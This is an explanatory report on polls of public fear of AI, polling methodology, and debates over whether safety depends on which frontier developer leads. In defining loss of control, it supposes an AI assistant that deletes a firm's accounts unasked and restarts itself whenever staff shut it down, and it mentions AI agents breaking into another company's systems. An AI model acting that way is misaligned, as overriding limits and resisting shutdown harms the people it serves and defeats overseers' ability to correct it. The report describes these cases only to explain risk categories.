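# Public fear of artificial intelligence, and whether its safety depends on who leads its development

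## The two questions and the terms needed to follow them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed a human mind, such as translating a letter, writing a program or planning a journey. Since the early 2020s most attention has gone to general-purpose models, large systems that learn from enormous quantities of text, images and code and that companies can sell for thousands of uses. The few organisations with the money and computing power to train the most capable models are usually called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of them are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

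Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI worries them, which raises the question of what exactly the public fears. A second question, the subject of an older dispute among researchers, executives and campaigners, is whether the safe development of AI depends on who leads it, meaning which developer has the most capable systems.

The question about fear concerns what people believe, so researchers answer it mainly by asking them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys. It also distinguishes between perception (how people understand AI's role), attitude (whether they are for or against it), opinion (the judgements they state aloud), acceptance (their willingness to use it) and trust. An office worker may use a chatbot every day and still distrust the company that makes it, so usage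 figures don't measure trust. AGI was almost absent from the empirical studies in the review. Most dealt with AI in general or with its use in places such as hospitals, schools and police forces, so this literature is a better guide to feelings about existing products than about the systems developers hope to build.

The answer to the question about leadership depends on how AI systems behave, what companies do when safety costs them money, and how their rivals respond. A poll can't settle it, because even if four-fifths of a country believed that one company was safer than the others, that belief wouldn't make the company's systems less likely to fail. The public may have good reasons for its distrust, such as a company breaking a promise, but in that case the broken promise is the evidence, and the number of people who noticed it adds nothing.

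Polls do bear on consent. In a Daily Maverick column, Steven Boykey Sidley argues that the public has a legitimate claim to a say in how any system that shapes billions of lives is governed. He maintains this while granting that many voters are underinformed, and his argument would hold even if the public had misjudged the danger.

### Kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system. The everyday cases in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* are scams, fraud and blackmail. For example, a fraudster might copy a grandson's voice and phone his grandmother to ask for money.

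Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that nobody can reliably stop or correct. A small example would be an AI assistant that is told to free storage space on a firm's computers, deletes the firm's accounts though nobody wanted it to, and restarts itself each time the staff shut it down. A chatbot that gives the wrong time for a train has only made an ordinary mistake, because the traveller can ignore the answer and the developer can fix the chatbot.

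Other harms can occur even when no user is malicious and the machine obeys. Job loss is the clearest example. An insurer buys a system that handles claims as well as its clerks do, and dismisses the clerks. Concentrated power is harder to see. If most people in a country put their questions about news, health and elections to the same two or three chatbots, the companies that decide how those chatbots answer gain influence that no voter gave them. Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that six people are determining the future of eight billion. The number is rhetorical, but his complaint doesn't depend on its being exact.

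This division roughly follows the one in the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned the report, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the experts had full discretion over its content. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes systemic risks as broad harms to society from widespread use. Loss of control falls under malfunctions and labour-market effects under systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malfunctions also include ordinary unreliability, which *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of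 Industry, Science and Resources, illustrates with misleading information. Developers use similar categories. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named misuse, economic disruption and loss of control as the dangers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The term describes how bad the outcome would be, whatever its cause. Misuse, for example through an engineered disease, or loss of control could lead to such an outcome.

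The distinctions matter for the dispute about leadership because a careful developer, one that gives up some speed to make its systems safer, can do more about some harms than others. It can refuse to help fraudsters and can test its models for disobedience. It can do much less for the insurer's clerks, who lose their jobs because the system is reliable. And if it pulls far ahead of other developers, power becomes more concentrated, even if its intentions are good.

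### The main frontier developers

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's stated aim in *Our structure* is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board and held 26% of the shares when the new structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The shares do not yet trade publicly, but the company's president expects it to be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

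Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026, the date in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its incorporation papers, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2026)), commit it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders can outvote neither, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) sets out. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Its power runs through the directors it elects and removes, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

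Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation. DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Google also has a stake in Anthropic, so Alphabet gains when a rival frontier developer does well. The Tech Portal puts that stake at more than $100 billion at the offer price.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds its models in-house. It too is an ordinary listed corporation, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it through shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's share structure to this arrangement, among others, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. In 2025 Zuckerberg said his aim was "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

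xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported; the older name remains common. SpaceX is a listed corporation registered in Texas, and Musk holds about 82% of its votes, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk To Merge SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Musk founded xAI with the declared aim of understanding the universe.

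These facts are little help in judging which developers are careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind declare almost the same purpose, so you can't distinguish them by its wording. Legal form alone doesn't help much either, because the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against purpose, but the duty doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

### Three answers to the question of who leads

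One answer is that AI's safety depends on the character and governance of the leading developer. On this view, a developer with conscientious managers, a board that can overrule them and a strict safety framework (published rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires) will build safer systems than a reckless one, so it matters a great deal that the careful developer leads.

Others answer that safety depends on the competition between developers. They say the developers are in a race, meaning a contest that rewards whoever arrives first and in which safety work takes time or resources. They argue that this pressure will push any leader towards the same shortcuts.

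A bleaker answer is that AI is dangerous no matter who develops it. If nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers, a careful developer of good character would run into the same disaster as a careless one.

These views differ on what would happen if the leading developer changed places overnight with a rival of very different character. If the danger depends on the leader's character, it would change at once. If it depends on competition, it would stay about the same until something eased the rivalry. If it comes from the technology itself, even ending the rivalry would help only by giving people time to learn what nobody yet knows.

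People may hold more than one of these views, as Amodei seems to, since each can be partly true. On the day of the listing he promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", which asks the public to rely on the company's character. But *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 he had published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down, so that research into making AI systems safe could catch up with their abilities. He would not need to ask this of other companies if one company's restraint were enough. His reason, that the safety research is not finished, also lends some support to the view that the technology is dangerous whoever builds it. Amodei has a company to promote, so his statements are better evidence of what he professes than of what is true. Moran also mentions a lawsuit in which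 a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic, which calls itself safety-focused, and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

### How a national poll works

A national poll questions about a thousand people to estimate how some 260 million American adults would answer. This works if the thousand are chosen at random. Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020) illustrates this with a giant tub of marbles, half blue and half red. If you draw 500 without looking, you will seldom get exactly 250 of each, but you will usually get close, perhaps 240 and 260. Sampling people is harder, because a pollster may have to call thousands of them to find a few hundred who will talk.

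Many pollsters now work online and find respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, the pollster picks telephone numbers or postal addresses at random, invites whoever is there to join, and sends the members surveys over months or years. For an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often by signing up on a website that rewards them for answering. Opt-in samples are cheap and quick, but nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in one, and PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* warns that volunteers may differ from everyone else. In a poll about AI, for example, people who fill in web surveys for small rewards may well be more comfortable with computers than the general public.

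Pollsters correct for lopsided samples by weighting. Suppose that people over 65 make up 20% of adults but 30% of respondents. The pollster counts each of their answers as two-thirds (20 divided by 30) and each younger person's answer as about 1.14 (80 divided by 70), so that the sample matches the adult population's balance of these age groups. Pollsters do the same for sex, education, race and region. Weighting corrects only for differences in traits the pollster has measured. If the over-65s who responded are more comfortable with computers than other people their age, weighting by age won't correct for that.

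The margin of error states how far a result may stray because of chance in who was in the sample. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of people and p the share giving a certain answer. The figure 1.96 sets the level of confidence at 95%, so that if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within the margin of the true value. Pollsters normally take p as one half, which gives the widest margin. With 1,000 people, 0.25 divided by 1,000 is 0.00025, the square root of that is 0.0158, and 1.96 times 0.0158 is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. A reported 50% therefore means something between 47% and 53%.

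For a subgroup of 200 within the same poll, such as adults under 30, the same steps give 0.069, or about 7 points. The subgroup is a fifth the size of the full sample, but the margin grows only by the square root of five, slightly more than double. The margin is larger still when comparing two subgroups. If 50% of one group of 200 and 58% of another say they fear AI, the margin on the difference is nearly 10 points, so the 8-point gap could be chance. Between two polls of 1,000 people each, a share has to change by more than about 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

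Weighting widens these margins because some people's answers count for more than others'. Statisticians call the increase in variability the design effect, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises pollsters to include it in the margin they publish. If weighting raised the variance by half, the margin for a survey of 1,000 people would rise from 3.1 points to 3.8.

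The formula lacks this justification for opt-in samples, because the people in them were not chosen at random. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* explains that a margin of error for such a sample depends on assumptions about how the volunteers resemble the population. Making a skewed sample larger does not correct it. In 1936 the American magazine Literary Digest polled telephone owners, car owners and country club members about the presidential election. Dawn notes that a margin of error would have been meaningless, because the sample left out less affluent voters.

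Researchers can measure how much the recruitment method matters when the true answer is on record. In 2021 Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and compared the results with 28 benchmarks, many of them from government statistics. Results from the probability panels differed from the benchmarks by 2.6 points on average, and those from the opt-in samples by 5.8. Each sample was meant to have about 5,000 people, for which the formula gives a margin of error of 1.4 points, so even the probability panels erred by more than chance in sampling would explain. The margin of error also leaves out wording effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is phrased, and there is no official record against which to check opinions about AI.

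## How many people fear AI, and what they fear

About half of American adults say that AI worries them more than it excites them. Polls that repeat the same question over several years are the best evidence on whether that worry is growing. Any bias from the question's wording should be about the same each time, so the change between polls is more reliable than the level in any one poll.

### The trend since 2021

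Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the latest round, in June 2026, it surveyed 3,488 members of its probability panel. According to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, by age.

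| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost the whole increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The release of ChatGPT in late November 2022 is the most obvious explanation, but with only one survey a year, its effect can't be separated from that of other events in those months. Since 2023 the total has stayed between 50% and 52%. With 3,488 respondents, the margin of error is at least 1.7 points, so these small changes could be chance.

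Concern stayed flat overall, but it moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among people under 30, it rose by 13 points after 2023 and reached 55%, the first majority Pew has found in that age group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell by 12 points. Even if each age group had only 400 respondents, the margin of error on a change between two surveys would be about 7 points before weighting, so either change is unlikely to be due to chance. Among people aged 30 to 49 and those over 65, concern had essentially stopped rising by 2023. The share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

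The starting point of the series needs some caution because Pew worded the question differently in 2021, as Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. That year's question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. People who have just read about speech recognition may well feel calmer than people left to imagine AI for themselves, so the change in wording could explain part of the early rise. It can't explain why young adults kept growing more worried after older adults had stopped, because every age group answered the same question each year.

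Two other pollsters found bigger recent changes. Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, asks people by telephone whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports on 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by 4, so on balance more of the rise came from the undecided than from the optimists. A second poll with the same title, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed on 30 September and put the share expecting more harm at 53%, a difference small enough to be chance.

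Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University also offers a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Gallup and Pew both found little change over the full three years and differ only about the dip in the middle, possibly because Pew asks how people feel while Gallup asks what they think AI does. Someone can come to see more benefits in a technology without feeling easier about it. If the dip was real, Quinnipiac began its series near the bottom of it, and some of its 11-point rise is a return to an earlier mood.

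Gallup's figures for young adults support Pew's. Among people under 30, the share who saw more harm than good from AI went from 30% in 2023 to 27%, then 36%, then 47% in 2026. It is therefore safe to say that Americans became more worried between 2022 and 2023, and that young adults have grown more worried since. It is much less certain that the country as a whole is more worried now than in 2023.

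### What Americans fear

Job loss is the fear that pollsters have measured most often. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. When Gallup asked about the next 10 years, 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% in 2025. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% did, up from 56% a year earlier. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that he can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and his own job disappearing.

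In October 2026, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about a longer list of risks in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that the share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the elimination of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality, and 33% for human extinction.

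The item on hacking could fall under either misuse or loss of control. A respondent might have been thinking of a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank, or of an AI system that breaks in without being told to. The fear of losing one's own judgement falls under neither. A student who lets a chatbot decide what to read, what to write and finally what to study could lose the habit of deciding, even though the system worked as intended and nobody meant any harm. Nearly as many people rated this risk high as did so for job loss, which suggests that the public worries about dependence as well as income.

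Extinction came last on the list, but about as many people rated that risk high as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%). Quinnipiac's September figure was much higher, at 73%, but it included everyone who was at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and people can be somewhat concerned about a danger without rating it high.

The main questions and answers stand together below. Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

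| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 52% more concerned, 37% both, 9% more excited |
| Pew Research Center | Same survey | Over the next 20 years, will AI lead to fewer jobs in the US, more jobs, or not much difference? | 71% fewer, 5% more, 10% not much difference, 14% not sure |
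| Gallup | 4–11 May 2026; 3,270 | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 | "How concerned are you about AI"? | 38% very, 42% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | In your day-to-day life, will AI do more good or more harm? | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
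| Quinnipiac University | Same survey | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| ABC News | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

Polls have found that 39%, 52% or 80% of Americans are worried about AI. Much of the difference comes from the answers people could choose. Pew and Gallup offered a middle position, and only 9% chose the favourable one. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone chose one side or the other, and 42% called AI good. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about concern and excitement separately. It found that 80% were concerned and 35% were excited, so at least 15% were both, and many of these people could have chosen Pew's middle answer. Despite these differences, negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five probability-sample surveys that Roser compared,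 which came from these four pollsters and the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

People are more pessimistic about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good for them. The gap is wider for jobs. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, and 10% were very concerned. That 30% was up from 21% a year earlier. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. That may be so, but the two answers don't conflict. If AI eliminated one job in ten, opportunities would shrink but nine in ten workers would keep their jobs, so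 a worker could reasonably expect fewer opportunities without worrying about their own job.

Opinion also varies with what AI is used for. In March, 64% of Americans thought it would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. For health care, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good. The results of a poll about "AI" in general combine opinions on these different uses, and will depend on which use respondents think of first.

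Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, is different from fear of AI. Large majorities of voters in the November 2026 elections opposed building them in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). When Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of three possible reasons in March, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, all of which could also be objections to a steelworks.

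The Chapman Survey of American Fears, an annual study by Chapman University in California, asked 1,221 adults in April 2026 about AI and other things that frighten people. A Greek news report, Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, gives the results. Corrupt government officials ranked first at 61.1%, followed by American involvement in another world war at 58%. Harm from AI to the political process ranked third at 51.9%, level with the fear that a loved one will fall seriously ill (51.8%), and harm from AI to the economy ranked seventh at 49.7%. The gap between third and seventh place is smaller than the margin of error, so the order within that group means little. AI's arrival in the top ten is not a sign of growing fear, because the researchers had not included questions specifically about AI in earlier years.

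### Who is more worried

In the United States, Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, a reversal since 2021. That year, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2023, those shares had jumped to 59% and 46%. By June 2026, the Republican share had fallen to 49% and the Democratic share had risen to 56%, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The share of Democrats who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs also rose, from 58% to 75% in two years, while the Republican share hardly changed.

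Most of the change came from the ends of the political spectrum. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties showed no significant change. This pattern fits better with people responding to party politics than with people reacting mainly to AI itself. Moderates had the same products and much the same news, so a reaction to AI should have changed their views too. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, which gives his supporters a reason to play down the danger and his opponents a reason to stress it. Pew did not test this explanation.

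The gap between the parties is wider when polls count only strong concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Adding those who were somewhat concerned raises the shares to 89% and 78%. In a September poll by YouGov and The Economist, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap also depends on the type of risk. In the ABC poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking, but 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality, an issue on which the parties disagreed long before chatbots existed.

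Older people are no longer clearly more worried about AI than younger people. On Pew's question, the under-30s, at 55%, are now close to the over-65s, and on several other questions they are more negative. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 onwards) expected fewer job opportunities, against 57% of people born before 1946. But expectations of harm in daily life hardly differed by age, at 55% among Generation Z and 58% among baby boomers. Young adults differ mainly in their worry about work and the state of society, as one might expect of people with most of their working lives ahead of them.

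In the same poll, more women (61%) than men (49%) expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The gap between income groups was larger, with 60% of people in households earning less than $50,000 a year expecting more harm, compared with 41% in households earning above $200,000. In the richest group 52% expected more good, making it the only group in Quinnipiac's breakdown where optimists outnumbered pessimists. The contrast is large, although the exact figures for the richest households are uncertain because the subgroup is small.

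Education has a mixed effect. College graduates were less likely than other adults to expect AI to do more harm than good in their own lives (51% against 58%), but slightly more likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs (73% against 68%). Similarly, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, half of college graduates used AI tools regularly, but graduates were also the group most worried about AI taking jobs (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*). Many graduates do the kind of written work that chatbots do best, which may make it easier for them to see both how AI can help them and how it threatens their jobs.

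In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, against 55% of those who never used it. Fear may fade as people get used to AI, or people who were less afraid to begin with may have been readier to try it. In Quinnipiac's poll, though, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their lives (40% against 22%), so knowledge seems to go with stronger opinions in both directions.

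The national trend also doesn't suggest that familiarity with AI makes people less afraid of it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points. Familiarity may still calm some people, but if so, something else outweighed that effect.

### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Concern was lowest in South Korea,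 at 16%, and nearly as low in India, at 19%, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*.

Between February and May 2026, Pew again surveyed opinion on AI, questioning 41,113 adults in 35 countries and adding its American results. This time it tested whether worry about AI rises with national wealth. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), are medians for 18 high-income countries, such as Britain, Japan and Poland, and 18 middle-income ones, such as Brazil, India and Nigeria.

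| Share of adults | High-income | Middle-income |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Expect fewer jobs within 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure about jobs | 22% | 34% |
| Expect a wider gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |

Expectations about AI's effects on jobs and inequality generally rise with a country's GDP per capita. Concern and excitement about AI are much less closely related to it.

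South Korea suggests that people can expect AI to cause job losses without being mainly concerned about it. South Korea, Australia and the United States are among the countries where roughly seven in ten adults or more expect AI to cause job losses, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). A year earlier, only about one in six South Koreans was mainly concerned about AI.

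Another possible reason for low fear is that people have heard little about AI. In around half of the countries Pew surveyed, those who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect job losses, and those who had heard less were generally more likely to be unsure. In India, 39% had heard or read nothing about AI, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries*. Only 29% of Indians expected fewer jobs, but 35% were unsure and no more than 21% expected additional jobs, so the 29% figure is low in large part because many people were undecided.

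Uncertainty doesn't explain the whole difference between rich and poorer countries, though. Among people who gave an opinion, about 71% in high-income countries expected fewer jobs (55 divided by 78), compared with about 55% in middle-income countries (36 divided by 66). Leaving out the unsure narrows the gap only from 19 points to 16. The calculation is rough, because the medians for two different answers may not come from the same country, but it suggests that people in poorer countries who have an opinion are also more hopeful about work.

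Which groups worry most depends on the question. In 2025, older people, women, the less educated and those who used the internet less were especially likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. In 2026, younger adults were more pessimistic than older ones about jobs in countries including Canada, France, India and Indonesia. In India, 33% of adults under 35 expected fewer jobs, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. In many middle-income countries, better educated people were also more likely to expect job losses, largely because people with less schooling more often said they weren't sure. Women were more pessimistic than men about jobs in 11 countries, most of them rich.

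In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. In Pew's survey, concern outweighed excitement in the medians for both groups of countries. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions. Many of the people Pew surveyed said they were equally concerned and excited, and they could easily report positive feelings if Gallup asked about such feelings. Like Pew, Gallup found high levels of worry in Western countries, according to Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*.

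## How far the polls can be believed

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About two weeks later, in a poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The two questions measured different things, since people can be concerned about a threat without thinking the risk is high. Sampling error can't explain the 40-point gap. Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 people, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, and Ipsos questioned 2,545, which gives about 2 points. Opinion is also unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks.

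### Two questions about extinction

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, while ABC asked how large the risk was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and tell ABC that the risk was not high.

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities noted another difficulty with questions about concern. People who say they are very concerned about extinction may mean that they think it likely, that it would be terrible, or only that the thought makes them anxious, and pollsters count all these answers together.

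The answer scales widen the gap. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. ABC's 33% has no equivalent of the "somewhat concerned" group. It probably combines only the answers "high" and "very high", judging by two news reports on the poll. UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, from Taiwan, uses both terms for the extinction item, and iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, from the Czech Republic, uses both for job loss.

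The level of fear found in a poll for Politico depends on whether moderate answers are counted. The research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online, between 13 and 15 September, about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* combines all three groups to get 63%. Without the moderate group the figure is 37%, close to Quinnipiac's 38% and ABC's 33%. So a third of Americans or slightly more seem to choose a strong answer under any of the three wordings, though some of that agreement may be coincidence, since being very concerned is not the same as seeing a significant risk.

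None of these scales defines its words with numbers. In September Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Two people who believed him might still tick different boxes, because a 10% chance seems low for rain but high for a plane crash. We therefore can't work out from these polls how likely the public thinks extinction is.

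The two polls also asked their questions in different settings. ABC put extinction in a list with hacking, job loss and other risks, and people who rate a list tend to compare the items. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so extinction may have looked remote beside hacking. Quinnipiac asked about human survival in a separate question. Its interviewers also speak to people by telephone (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), while ABC's respondents answered online. It may feel more callous to tell a stranger that you aren't at all concerned about human survival than to click a box saying so. To measure the effect of each difference, a pollster would have to change one at a time and give each version to a randomly chosen half of the same sample.

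Polls on this fear have produced widely different figures since at least 2023. In May of that year, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). A month earlier, Rethink Priorities had estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. A YouGov poll that spring set no time limit and found that 44% thought it very or somewhat likely. The figure seems to rise when the question uses a looser verb, such as "threaten", or covers a longer period.

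### What a change of wording can do

Rethink Priorities tested how far the wording of that YouGov poll had shaped its results. YouGov had asked about an open letter in which technology leaders called for a pause on some AI research. Depending on the version of the question, 58–61% supported a pause and 19–23% opposed it. One version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, which might have nudged people towards agreeing. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a version that mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. In response, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% were unsure.

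The more neutral wording may not explain the drop of 7 to 10 points, because the comparison is between two separate polls, to which people were not randomly assigned. One of YouGov's own versions stated the opposing case and still found 60% in support. In the retest, Rethink Priorities also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, using almost the same words as Monmouth University had in January. It found 70% in favour, where Monmouth had found 55%. If nearly identical questions can produce a difference of 15 points, the sample, the answer options or the date could easily produce one of 10.

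The same two polls differed far more on whether AI would do more good than harm. Monmouth found that 9% expected more good, and Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to call the two equal. The results don't show how much each difference contributed, but they do show that a figure for the share of Americans who are hopeful about AI means little without the question and its answer options.

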